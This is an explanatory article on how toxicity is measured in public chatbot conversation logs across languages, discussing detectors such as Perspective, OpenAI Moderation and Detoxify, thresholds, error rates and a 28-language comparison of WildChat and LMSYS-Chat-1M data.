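# Toxicity in chatbot conversations across languages, and what it means for content moderation

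## What toxicity means in a chatbot log and how it is measured

In research on online text, toxicity means language that is rude, hateful, threatening, sexual or otherwise harmful. Researchers first used the word for comment sections and social media, and now also use it for conversations with chatbots. Chatbots are programs such as ChatGPT that answer typed messages using a large language model, a system that has learned to produce text from enormous amounts of it. People talk to chatbots in dozens of languages, and several research groups have published large collections of these conversations. The share of messages that automatic detectors mark as toxic in these collections varies by language.

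A difference like that could have several explanations. Speakers of one language may really send chatbots more abusive or sexual messages. The people who use a given service in Russian may want it for different things than the people who use it in English. Or the detector may be wrong, since most detectors were trained largely on English examples and may make different errors in other languages. The cause matters for content moderation, the work of deciding which messages to block, restrict or pass to a human reviewer, because each explanation calls for a different remedy.

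### What a chat log records

A chat log is a transcript with data attached. Each record in LMSYS-Chat-1M (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), a public log of a million conversations, contains an ID, the name of the chatbot's model, the text, a language tag and the output of a moderation tool for every message. WildChat (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a log of similar size, adds the time and the user's approximate location. Neither service required users to register, so researchers can see what language a message is in, but not whether it is the writer's first language.

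The basic unit is the turn, which is one user message and the assistant's reply, though many papers also call the user's message alone a "user turn". Studies usually score the message and the reply separately because either can be toxic without the other. A user may ask for a racist joke and get a polite refusal, or ask for an innocent bedtime story and get something obscene. A single label for the whole exchange wouldn't show whether the toxicity came from the user or the chatbot.

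Using a single label for both the prompt and the reply causes problems. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) built a test set of about 10,000 examples from real conversations, with one label for toxicity and another for jailbreaking, which means tricking a chatbot into producing what its makers trained it to refuse. When *CourtGuard* (2026) re-examined those labels, many disagreements came from jailbreak attempts that the chatbot had refused, so the prompt was labelled but the reply was safe. Some records had no reply. WildGuard, a moderation tool from the research institute Ai2, avoids this problem by separately classifying whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.

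The third question is useful because a detector can flag a reply even when the chatbot refused the request. OpenAI warns developers that this can happen when the refusal discusses the harmful content. A prompt can also contain abuse without the user abusing anyone, as when someone pastes in an abusive email and asks for a translation.

### Three tools, three definitions

In practice, a detector's labels define what "toxic" means, and the detectors that recur in this research have quite different labels.

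Perspective is a free scoring service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. Jigsaw developed it around news comments and Wikipedia discussions, and its definition of toxicity fits that setting. Perspective API's *How it Works* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably cause another participant to quit the conversation. Separate scores cover severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit language. The definition combines rudeness with the effect on others, but Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the people who labelled the training comments could call a comment toxic on either ground alone. The definition also fits chatbots poorly, because a private chat has no third person to drive away and the chatbot will not leave. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement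 and Transition Period* sets Perspective's closure for December 31, 2026, so from now on the service will matter mainly for reading past research.

OpenAI's Moderation API (an API is an interface that lets one program call another) covers content that a provider might want to keep off its service. Its current model has thirteen categories in six families: harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content, violence, and "illicit" content, meaning advice on committing illegal acts. The categories depend little on whether a message is polite. A courteous question about how to shoplift belongs in the illicit category, even though it wouldn't drive anyone out of a discussion. A programmer's message swearing at a piece of broken code is profane, but it harasses no one and fits none of the thirteen categories well.

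OpenAI's list of categories has also grown. Creo's *An bhfuil Gaeilge agat?*, a 2024 study of European languages in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, used OpenAI scores for eleven categories, which did not include the two illicit ones. No category therefore covered requests for shoplifting advice.

Detoxify, the third tool, is an open-source library from the moderation company Unitary, and its name covers three different models. Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, the documentation page, traces each one to a public competition that Jigsaw ran:

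- "original" learned from Wikipedia comments and has labels for toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threat, insult and identity hate;
- "unbiased" learned from a set of news-site comments called Civil Comments, with extra training to stop it from treating the mere mention of, say, a religion as toxic, and it adds a label for sexually explicit text;
- "multilingual" combines both sources, though the competition behind it graded only the general toxicity score.

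Up to ten people rated each comment for these competitions on a scale from "Very Toxic" to "Not Toxic", with "Hard to Say" in between. The scale's wording again refers to leaving a discussion, so Detoxify follows Perspective's definition of toxicity. A study that runs both Detoxify and OpenAI's tool over the same log applies two definitions, so their flag rates can differ even if neither tool makes a mistake.

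Newer detectors include guard models, which are language models that judge whether a prompt or a reply is unsafe. Some, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, take a written policy as part of their input, so whoever writes the policy chooses the definition of toxicity, as Hartmann and colleagues note.

### Which languages each tool covers

Perspective supports eighteen languages: Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, English, French, German, Hindi, Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English), Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Swedish. OpenAI's guide to its moderation tool does not list supported languages.

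The languages Detoxify covers depend on the model. "Original" and "unbiased" are English models, while "multilingual" covers English, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Turkish and Russian. Unitary advises against testing "multilingual" on any other language. Readers therefore need to know which model a paper used, but Zhao and colleagues give only their threshold. Their results include a sexually explicit label, which rules out "original" and leaves "unbiased" and "multilingual". If they used "unbiased", they applied an English model to a log in which nearly half of the turns are in other languages.

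All of these models return a score even for text in a language they do not support, and that score looks like any other. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by limiting its toxicity analysis to the languages that Detoxify supports. This is the careful choice, but it excludes Japanese, the second most common language in the paper's data.

### From a message to a flag

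A student might type one of Detoxify's example sentences to a chatbot: "I am tired of writing this stupid essay."

First, a program guesses the language. WildChat used a tool called lingua-py on each turn, and LMSYS-Chat-1M used one called Polyglot. Full English sentences are easy to identify, but short messages are much harder. Creo found the single word "Test" tagged as Estonian, which is one reason he dropped conversations that opened with fewer than five words. A single tag also cannot record code-switching, the mixing of languages within a message or conversation. For example, one WildChat user asks in Chinese how to write a paper's "introduction", with that word in English.

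The detector then gives the text a score between 0 and 1 for each label. This kind of detector is a neural network trained to approximate human ratings of many thousands of comments. Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?* reports a toxicity score of 0.997 for the student's sentence, and 0.0005 when the word "stupid" is removed, even though the word describes an essay, not a person. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, perhaps eighty or ninety English words, so it would miss a long reply that turned nasty in its third paragraph.

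Hartmann and colleagues explain that a Perspective score of 0.8 should not be read as an 80% chance that a message is toxic, because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection that was half toxic and half harmless. If 0.8 did mean 80% in that collection, a toxic message would be four times as likely as a harmless one to get that score. In a log where only 5% of messages are toxic, a message with that score would then have a 0.05 × 4 / (0.05 × 4 + 0.95) chance of being toxic, or about 17%.

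The last step is to choose a threshold, the score above which a text counts as flagged, and there is no standard one. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2024) reports that users of Perspective generally pick a value between 0.5 and 0.7. Zhao and colleagues set 0.1 for Detoxify after initial experiments, and Yan and colleagues adopted their threshold. *sharetrawl*, a data set of chatbot conversations, includes flags from Detoxify's "original" model at a threshold of 0.5. OpenAI's tool returns a true-or-false decision alongside its scores, but the company says that it will keep upgrading the model and that thresholds developers set on the scores may need adjusting.

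The student's sentence clears every one of these thresholds. A message that scores 0.3 is toxic in one study and harmless in another.

### Two kinds of error

A flag can be wrong in two ways, and the usual measures keep them apart. Here is an invented log of 1,000 messages, 50 of which competent human judges would call toxic:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 40 | 10 | 50 |
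| Harmless | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

A detector might check 1,000 messages, 50 of them toxic, and flag 40 of the toxic messages and 38 of the harmless ones. Its recall is the share of toxic messages it catches, which is 40 of 50, or 80%. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless messages it flags, which is 38 of 950, or 4%. Its precision is the share of its flags that are right, which is 40 of 78, or about 51%.

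This detector wrongly flags only 4% of harmless messages, but almost half of its flags are mistakes because harmless messages outnumber toxic ones nineteen to one. The flag rate, 7.8%, is also higher than the true rate of toxic messages, 5%. Lowering the threshold would move messages from the second column to the first in both rows, which raises both recall and the false positive rate. The right balance between them depends on what happens after a flag. A moderator may accept many false alarms if flagged messages go to a human reviewer, but far fewer if a flag closes someone's account.

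The rows of the table require human judges, and judges disagree. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) collected judgements of Reddit comments in six languages and argues that many such disagreements reflect defensible readings of the same comment and shouldn't count as noise. A "true rate" therefore always depends on the definition of toxicity and the group of judges.

### Averages, messages and conversations

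Some studies report flag rates and others report mean scores, and the two can rank the same languages in opposite order. Suppose one of ten messages in one language scores 0.9 and the other nine score 0.01. The mean is about 0.1, and at a threshold of 0.5 the flag rate is 10%. If all ten messages in a second language score 0.2, the mean is twice as high but the flag rate is zero. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raises the second language's flag rate to 100%.

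Creo combines OpenAI's eleven category scores for each message as both a mean and a maximum. The mean adds another averaging step, which can hide a high score in one category. A message that scores 0.9 for sexual content and 0 for the other ten categories has a maximum of 0.9 but a mean of about 0.08.

The unit of counting matters just as much. Zheng and colleagues call a conversation unsafe if any message in it is flagged, so longer conversations have more chances to be counted as unsafe. If each message independently had a 3% chance of being flagged, a conversation of *n* messages would contain at least one flag with probability 1 − 0.97ⁿ, which is 11% for four messages and 46% for twenty. Real flags cluster in certain conversations, which reduces this effect but does not eliminate it. If speakers of one language hold longer conversations, their rate per conversation will be higher even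 when their messages are no more toxic than anyone else's. Yan and colleagues publish mean scores, rates per message and rates per conversation for the same log, which is unusual and helpful.

### High-resource and low-resource languages

The amount of data available to train a toxicity detector varies widely by language. High-resource languages, of which English is the extreme case, have large amounts of digital text and many labelled examples. Low-resource languages are short of one or both. For example, a language may have millions of web pages but hardly any comments that native speakers have rated for toxicity.

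Developers try to fill the gap by adapting English training data for other languages. Detoxify's multilingual model is built on XLM-RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook trained on web text in 100 languages, so it starts with some ability in all of them. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes the Jigsaw competition behind Detoxify's model, which tested detectors on six other languages but supplied training data with English labels. Unitary finished the training on translations of the English comments. The French insults in the training data are therefore mostly translated English ones, and an expression that offends only in French had little chance of being included.

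Small languages are also more exposed to errors in the first step, language identification. If a log has a million English messages and a hundred Estonian ones, and the language identifier labels one in ten thousand English messages as Estonian, half of the "Estonian" sample will be English.

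## What chatbot logs show about toxicity by language

Most of the evidence on toxicity in real chatbot conversations comes from two public logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Each came from a free website whose visitors agreed to let researchers publish what they typed. Creo's comparison of 28 languages of European origin, the most detailed using these logs, found large differences in toxicity between some of them, with English near the top. How much we can learn about a language from those differences depends on who used the two websites and what they used them for.

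### Who is in the two main logs

Zhao and colleagues built WildChat by offering free access to ChatGPT, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, through a public web page. In exchange, visitors let the researchers record their conversations. The site asked for that consent twice, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study of the stories people wrote there. The log has about a million conversations and more than 2.5 million turns. English makes up 53% of the turns, Chinese 13%, Russian 12%, and all other languages together 22%.

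Zheng and colleagues collected LMSYS-Chat-1M between April and August 2023 on a website that hosted 25 different models. Visitors could chat with one model or put the same question to two and compare the answers. About 210,000 visitors, counted by IP address, produced the million conversations. English was again the most common language, but Portuguese came second, followed by Russian, Chinese and Spanish. French accounted for only 1.5%, according to *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on a French government chatbot site.

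Counts of rarer languages are much less certain. Zheng and colleagues report more than 150 languages in their log of a million conversations, while Yan and colleagues list 65 for the same log. The two groups probably used different language identifiers and required different numbers of messages before counting a language.

Neither log is a random sample of chatbot users, and neither records age, gender or occupation. WildChat does give each user's country and state, which the researchers derived from IP addresses. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China or Russia when WildChat was running, which may help explain why Chinese and Russian rank so high in it. A free site that requires no account may also attract people who would rather not make certain requests under their own name. If that motive is stronger among speakers of some languages than others, it will make toxicity rates differ between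 languages.

### Mostly sexual content

Zhao and colleagues ran Detoxify and OpenAI's Moderation tool on WildChat. At least one tool flagged 10.46% of user turns and 6.58% of chatbot turns. Only 3.73% of user turns were flagged by both.

The two tools had a low level of agreement. OpenAI's tool flagged 6.05% of user turns in total, so Detoxify must have flagged about 8.1%. OpenAI's tool therefore flagged less than half of the turns that Detoxify flagged, and Detoxify flagged about 62% of those that OpenAI's tool flagged. Because the tools disagreed on so many individual messages, two studies of the same log could rank languages differently just because they used different detectors.

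Most of the toxicity measured in WildChat is sexual material, such as requests for erotic stories, which may break a service's rules without insulting anyone. OpenAI's tool labeled 88.51% of the user turns it flagged as "sexual". Comparatively little of the flagged content is hatred or threats.

The flagged content in LMSYS-Chat-1M is somewhat more varied. Zheng and colleagues found at least one flagged message in 54,427 conversations, or 5% of the log. Of these, 62% had a flag for sexual content, 39% for harassment, 17% for violence, 7% for hate and 2% for self-harm (a conversation can have several flags).

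Plain abuse is rare. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used word lists to search the user turns of a log that comes with OpenAI's moderation scores. The search found profanity in 0.79% of user turns, sexual content in 0.45%, insults in 0.086% and threats in 0.023%. The counts for insults and threats would be a third higher without a rule for very long messages, which often contain pasted books, fiction or code.

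Word lists and trained detectors both miss a great deal. Zheng and colleagues read samples of their log and found many harmful conversations that OpenAI's tool had not flagged. They then hand-labelled 110 messages, most of them toxic ones that an earlier version of the tool had missed, and tested several models on them. On a combined measure of precision and recall, from 0 to 1, the updated version of OpenAI's tool scored 0.36 and GPT-4 scored 0.71. The test was deliberately hard, so it doesn't measure the tool's recall on ordinary traffic, but it supports the researchers' view that the true share of harmful conversations is above 5%.

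### Creo's comparison of 28 languages

Creo pooled the two logs, which held nearly two million conversations. He dropped very short openings and conversations without toxicity scores, leaving 781,376 conversations in 28 languages, with 2,951,678 messages. He used the OpenAI scores that came with the logs rather than running a detector himself. For each language, he averaged the messages' mean scores and maximum scores over the eleven categories.

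The table gives his results for nine languages. The last column is a rough guide to how much data each row is based on. It comes from his separate analysis of user satisfaction, which covered only conversations with at least three messages.

| Language | User messages, mean of 11 categories | Assistant messages, mean of 11 categories | User messages, mean of highest category | Conversations with 3+ messages |
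|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.05 | 117 |
| Dutch | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.05 | 317 |
| English | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.05 | 194,132 |
| German | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.04 | 5,152 |
| Swedish | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.05 | 211 |
| French | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 4,931 |
| Spanish | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.02 | 7,170 |
| Portuguese | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 11,235 |
| Ukrainian | 0.0007 | 0.0005 | 0.006 | 401 |

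These are mean scores, so the English figure of 0.006 does not mean that 0.6% of English messages are toxic. Creo does not publish the share of messages flagged in each language.

The spread of the scores hints at that share. For English user messages, the highest-category score has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.18. If every message scored close to 0.05, the standard deviation would be near zero. A log in which about 7% of messages score around 0.7 and the rest score close to zero would produce both numbers. The real distribution is surely messier, but the English average must come mainly from a small group of high-scoring messages. That fits with OpenAI's tool flagging between 3% and 6% of user turns in these logs.

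User messages in Catalan, Dutch, English, German and Swedish had the highest average toxicity scores, followed closely by those in French. The English average was eight or nine times the Ukrainian one. Assistant messages ranked in much the same order, but English and German replies scored higher than the messages that prompted them, and Swedish replies scored lower.

Creo first applied the Kruskal-Wallis test to the user messages to find out whether such gaps could be due to chance. The test ranks all the messages from the lowest toxicity score to the highest and checks whether some languages rank higher than chance would allow. It suits toxicity scores because it doesn't assume that they follow a bell curve. He had rounded the scores to two decimal places so that the test would treat 0.001 and 0.002, for example, as a tie.

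The test found significant differences for the averaged score, for the highest score and for ten of the eleven categories. The exception was instructions for self-harm. (The paper's text names the general self-harm category as the exception, but its table of results shows a clear difference there.)

With this much data, however, even small differences can be statistically significant. Dividing the test statistic by the number of observations gives a common measure of effect size. For the averaged score, the statistic is 2,307. Even counting only one observation per conversation, the result is about 0.003, so language accounts for at most about 0.3% of the variation in how messages rank on that score. The figure is low partly because most of the data is English and most messages in every language score close to zero. A moderator can therefore infer very little from a message's language about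 whether it is toxic, even though the averages differ severalfold between languages.

Creo then compared the languages two at a time with Dunn's test, which uses the same ordering. Twenty-eight languages make 378 pairs, and at the usual 5% level about 19 of them would look different by chance alone. He therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which in effect multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons.

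Most pairs of smaller languages, such as Bulgarian and Finnish or Estonian and Slovak, did not differ significantly. Creo takes this to mean that a random message from one is equally likely to score higher or lower than a random message from the other, but there is too little data for the test to support that reading. Lithuanian, the language with the lowest scores, had only one conversation of three or more messages. English did not differ significantly from Croatian either, although the English mean is six times as high.

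English, Dutch, French and German did not differ significantly from one another, but English differed significantly from Greek, Italian, Polish, Portuguese, Romanian, Spanish, Swedish and Ukrainian. The difference from Swedish is surprising because the two languages have nearly the same mean score. The most likely explanation is that Dunn's test compares the ranks of scores rather than their means. A language with many slightly raised scores can differ in rank from one with a few very high scores, even if their means match.

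### What Creo concluded about moderation

Creo calls the differences in toxicity between languages perhaps his most striking finding. He concludes from them that moderation and toxicity detection need language-specific approaches, particularly for Dutch, English, German and Swedish. He says the differences may come from cultural background, the structure of the languages, bias in the toxicity scores, or some combination of these.

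The data don't fully support the conclusion, because nobody read a sample of high-scoring and low-scoring messages in each language to check the detector. If the Ukrainian scores are low because Ukrainian users asked for little that was harmful, moderators can reasonably spend their effort elsewhere. But if the detector failed to recognise harmful Ukrainian, then Ukrainian is the language that needs attention, and moderators who focused on the highest-scoring languages would overlook it.

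Pooling the two logs can also distort comparisons between languages. When Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's tool over both, it flagged 6.05% of user turns in WildChat but only 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A language whose speakers mostly used the LMSYS site would therefore tend to score lower in the pooled data, even if they behaved like everyone else on that site. Portuguese may be an example, because it is the second most common language in LMSYS-Chat-1M but ranks behind Chinese and Russian in WildChat. Separate results for each log would show how large this effect is.

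Languages also group differently on the social network Bluesky. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) compared toxicity scores per user there in the seven languages that Detoxify supports. English differed significantly from French but not from Portuguese, the reverse of Creo's result. The two studies used different detectors and different services, so the cause of the difference is unclear. Still, the difference makes it harder to treat a language's score as a fixed trait of its speakers.

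### Which version of WildChat

Some releases of WildChat leave out the conversations that detectors flagged as toxic. Comparing toxicity across languages in these releases would mostly measure what the detectors missed. Suppose a detector catches most erotic stories in English but few in Ukrainian. After filtering, the Ukrainian part of the log will contain more erotica than the English part, even if both had the same amount to begin with.

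Creo does not name the release he used, but its 990,372 conversations match the size of the full version, WildChat-1M-Full, which includes the flagged conversations. nyu-dice-lab's *wildchat 50m* is a collection of data sets that reuse the log's prompts. Several were built from WildChat-1M-Full in December 2024, the month of Creo's conference, and the largest of these have about 990,000 rows. Creo therefore almost certainly used the unfiltered log, and his averages don't have this problem.

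The question is more pressing for anyone repeating his analysis on newer data. WildChat-4.8M extends the log to July 31, 2025, according to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026). The public version of WildChat-4.8M has 3.20 million conversations. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) explains that the log's creators produced it by removing 1.54 million toxic conversations, almost a third of the full version.

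A third is far above the 10.46% of user turns that at least one detector flagged in the original WildChat. Part of the gap arises because the first figure counts conversations and the second counts turns, and a single toxic message can remove a whole conversation. The public version also contains a great many repeated prompts, which may explain more of the gap. The users and the models changed too, with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini producing 90% of the replies in the public version.

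Removing flagged conversations doesn't remove all toxic content from a chatbot log. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) reports that erotic, explicit and toxic content was still prevalent when people annotated story-writing prompts from the most recent version of WildChat.

### The languages without results

Creo compared 28 European languages, but not Chinese or Russian, the second and third most common languages in WildChat. The omission of Russian is odd, since he included Ukrainian. Chinese and Russian together account for a quarter of WildChat's turns, far more than most of the languages he compared. Japanese, Arabic, Hindi, Turkish, Korean, Vietnamese and Indonesian are also missing. He left out Basque and Breton because the logs had too few examples, and he suggests extending the study to non-European languages.

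Nobody seems to have published a comparable table for those languages since. The newer logs have language tags and toxicity scores for the same conversations, but the reported toxicity figures are broken down by platform rather than by language.

### Toxic messages and toxic replies

Creo tested only the users' messages for differences between languages, reasoning that users generally cause the toxicity in the assistant's replies. Yan and colleagues used ShareChat to measure how closely the two are related. For each conversation, they averaged the toxicity scores of the user's messages and, separately, of the chatbot's replies, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two averages on each of five platforms. The correlation is 1 if ranking the conversations by user toxicity and by chatbot toxicity gives the same order, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

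The correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.66 with Detoxify and from 0.45 to 0.63 with OpenAI's tool. Yan and colleagues took this to mean that more toxic users draw more toxic replies.

The effect may be smaller than it appears from those numbers. On ChatGPT, Detoxify's Spearman correlation was 0.66, but its Pearson correlation was only 0.30. Pearson uses the scores themselves rather than their ranks, so it gives more weight to the few highly toxic conversations. Most conversations in the log are harmless and have tiny scores, so much of the Spearman correlation must come from how these are ranked, even though a difference between 0.001 and 0.002 has no practical meaning.

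Mixing languages may also inflate the correlation. Yan and colleagues restricted their Detoxify flag rates to supported languages, but their correlation for ChatGPT covers 101,989 of the platform's 102,740 conversations. Only about 72% of ChatGPT messages are in supported languages, so the correlation must include many that are not. If Detoxify scores all Japanese text slightly higher than English text, for example, then Japanese users' messages and the replies to them will both score higher, and user and reply scores will correlate even if nobody has written anything toxic. Calculating the correlation within each language would remove this effect.

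LMSYS-Chat-1M shows that the link also depends on the model. For each model, Zheng and colleagues counted the conversations with a flagged user message and the conversations with a flagged reply:

| Model | All conversations | Flagged user message | Flagged reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 15,925 | 13,463 |
| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 7,083 | 6,721 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 831 | 53 |
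| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 368 | 109 |

Vicuna, an open model without safety training, gave flagged replies in nearly as many conversations as contained flagged user messages. Llama-2-13B-chat, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, gave flagged replies in about one conversation for every sixteen that contained flagged user messages. Users may also have chosen models based on what they wanted. Nearly a quarter of conversations with Vicuna-33B had a flagged user message, compared with 3% for the smaller Vicuna-13B, which handled almost half of the site's conversations.

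These counts reflect the behaviour of both the model and its users. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues gave six models the same 50 jailbreak conversations from the log and ran OpenAI's tool on the replies. The share of replies flagged varied more than fourfold between models. It was 16% for Llama-2-13B-chat, 18% for Claude 2, 34% for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% for Vicuna and 74% for Alpaca, another open model without safety training.

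The assistant's score for a language depends partly on which models its speakers happened to use. WildChat's users had only OpenAI's models, while Vicuna was the default on the LMSYS site. Creo's assistant scores combine data from both without adjusting for the model, and newer models have long since replaced the ones used.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that refusals made up about 2.5% of replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M and under 1% in WildChat. It also found that user prompts followed by positive feedback were slightly more toxic than other prompts. This may be because much of the flagged content is erotic fiction that users asked for and were pleased to get. If so, a moderator who treats flagged replies as harm to the user would misread those conversations.

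### Newer logs

Yan and colleagues built ShareChat differently from the older logs, by searching the Internet Archive for links that people had created to share their conversations publicly. They gathered 142,808 conversations dating from April 2023 to October 2025. Although the conversations cover 95 languages, English accounts for 61.8% of them and Japanese for 18.0%, and no other language reaches 3%.

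The share of turns that OpenAI's tool flagged is lower than in WildChat:

| Log | How the conversations were obtained | User turns flagged | Chatbot turns flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Visitors agreed to recording in exchange for free access | 6.05% | 5.18% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors accepted the site's terms of use | 3.08% | 4.12% |
| ShareChat | Users published a link | 2.9% | 3.2% |

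People tend not to publish conversations that embarrass them, and Yan and colleagues name this kind of selection as a limitation. Small gaps between the rows mean little because OpenAI has replaced the detector behind the older figures. But the difference between WildChat and ShareChat is large enough to suggest that selection could also distort comparisons between languages. If Japanese speakers are more cautious than English speakers about what they share, Japanese will look less toxic in ShareChat even if the two groups' conversations are equally toxic overall.

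ShareChat's results also vary considerably by platform. OpenAI's tool flagged 1.3% of user turns on Perplexity, a search service, and 4.0% on Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. For replies, the figures were 1.8% and 6.3%. Detoxify's highest rate of toxic replies was on Claude (6.4%), where OpenAI's tool flagged 3.1%, but the Claude figures come from only 946 conversations. On four of the five platforms, Detoxify flagged more user turns than OpenAI's tool did, and OpenAI's tool flagged more replies. If a study used one detector for users and the other for chatbots, its finding about which side is more toxic could therefore depend on which detector it used for each.

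*sharetrawl* extends ShareChat with links from web archives, code repositories, forums and Chinese public articles. In September 2026 it held 244,484 conversations from nine platforms, including the Chinese services Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen. A cheap language model first picked out suspicious conversations, then a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8, scored each of those from 0 to 100. Together they flagged 6.15% of all conversations, from 2.28% on Perplexity to 10.37% on Grok.

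That rate covers very different content from the 5% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, although the two figures are close. Of the 14,998 conversations flagged as harmful in *sharetrawl*, 12,564 are labeled "misinformation" and only 1,921 are labeled "sexual", so most of them would not count as toxic in the older logs.

*sharetrawl* also includes scores for single messages from several detectors. Detoxify flagged 1.69% of messages, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.80% of the same messages. Each conversation has a language tag, so a researcher with access could calculate each detector's rates by language and see which differences between languages appear with all of them. However, the tags come from ShareChat for the older conversations and from a language model for the newer ones.

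Other collections could fill some of the gaps. The French government's site has gathered several hundred thousand prompts and exchanges in French, and *compar:IA* describes plans to expand to other countries, beginning with Denmark. Companies hold far more data than any public log contains, but their reports leave out much of what a study of toxicity would need. *AI Fiction in the Wild* points out that companies' recent usage reports don't mention erotic or pornographic content.

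*How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) may have the most promising data for languages outside Europe. Its 1,252 participants, from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, donated their complete ChatGPT histories, 202,590 conversations in total, so the collection isn't limited to chats that someone chose to publish. It also records each person's age and gender, which WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M lack. The study looks at what people use ChatGPT for and does not break toxicity down by language. Doing so would first require correcting the language tags, because automatic detection makes mistakes with Hindi and Urdu typed in Latin letters.

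## What a difference in flag rates can and cannot prove

Two languages can have different flag rates even if their speakers behave alike, because the mix of tasks differs or because the detector makes more errors in one language. Some arithmetic shows how large these effects can be and what a researcher would have to measure to correct for them.

### The mix of tasks

Suppose the detector flags 10% of requests for stories and 1% of all other messages, whatever the language. In a language where 60% of messages ask for stories, the overall flag rate is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 1% = 6.4%. In a language where only 10% do, it is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.9%. The first rate is more than three times the second, even though both kinds of message are as likely to be flagged in one language as in the other. Statisticians call this a composition effect.

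The flag rates are invented, but the mix of tasks varies in real logs. Murayama, Miyazaki and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception*, sorted WildChat interactions by purpose, using a classifier trained on screenshots of ChatGPT conversations from Twitter. "Search" made up 56% of the Dutch interactions, 29% of the English ones and 20% of the Japanese ones. Casual dialogue made up 8% in English and 2% in Chinese.

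The usual remedy is standardisation, which demographers use to compare death rates between countries with older and younger populations. A researcher calculates the flag rate for each task in each language, then averages those rates using the same mix of tasks for every language. If stories make up 35% of the mix, both invented languages have a standardised rate of 0.35 × 10% + 0.65 × 1% = 4.15%, and the gap disappears. If one language had the higher rate for stories and the other had the higher rate for everything else, their ranking would depend on the chosen mix, so it helps to publish the rate for each task too.

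The same method works for the date and the chatbot's model, and both matter in WildChat. Zhao and colleagues found that in April and May 2023 the detectors flagged a larger share of chatbot turns than of user turns. The chatbot's share then fell sharply, a drop they attribute mainly to an OpenAI model update on June 27. If speakers of one language discovered the site in April and speakers of another in the autumn, the first group would have received toxic replies more often, even to identical requests.

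What people asked for also changed over time. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared the newer WildChat-4.8M log with conversations on Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Between March 2023 and September 2024, the share of WildChat conversations that asked the chatbot to write or edit something rose from 22.8% to 55.3%.

Adjusting for users is harder because the logs contain so little about them. A partial solution is to average each user's results first and then average across users, as Hicke and Tomlinson do, so that every user has the same weight however many messages they send. But equal weights can't correct for differences in who the users are. On Copilot, Hicke and Tomlinson traced most changes over time to new users with different habits, since existing users changed little. Flag rates in two languages could differ for the same reason, if students dominate one and novelists the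 other.

Standardising for task, model version and month together leaves little data for each combination. Five tasks, the six model versions in WildChat and the thirteen months it covers make 390 combinations. Murayama and colleagues had 1,471 Dutch interactions, an average of fewer than four per combination. Regression can work with less data, but it requires assumptions, for example that the effect of a task is the same in every month.

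Standardisation can also remove the difference under study. If Catalan users ask for more erotic stories than Spanish users, and the researcher treats "erotic story" as a task, the adjusted rates may be equal. Those rates are useful for checking whether Catalan users are more likely to be flagged for the same kind of request, but not for estimating how much sexual content a Catalan moderator should expect.

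### Repeated prompts and wrong language labels

The composition of WildChat's German data is extremely skewed. Murayama and colleagues found that over half of some 15,000 interactions labelled German began with the same prompt, "Gib mir nur 10 Keywords..." ("Give me only 10 keywords..."). A script probably sent most of these. If the detector never flags this prompt, the overall German flag rate will be less than half the rate for the other German interactions.

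The prompt may also explain why the classifier put 66% of German interactions under "support", compared with 30% of French ones and 31% of Russian ones. If exactly half of the German interactions were keyword prompts and the classifier labeled all of them "support", that category would make up about 32% of the rest, close to the Russian share.

Creo's German averages probably include many of these prompts. He dropped opening messages of fewer than five words, and the part of the prompt quoted above already has five. He does not mention removing repeats. If the keyword prompts score close to zero, the other German messages must be more toxic on average than his table shows.

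Murayama and colleagues also found Chinese text in some of the interactions labelled Japanese, so the flag rate for "Japanese" partly reflects Chinese text. The language labels in LMSYS-Chat-1M are also unreliable, according to *FactBench* (2024), which built a test of factual accuracy from that log and used a language model to identify each conversation's language again.

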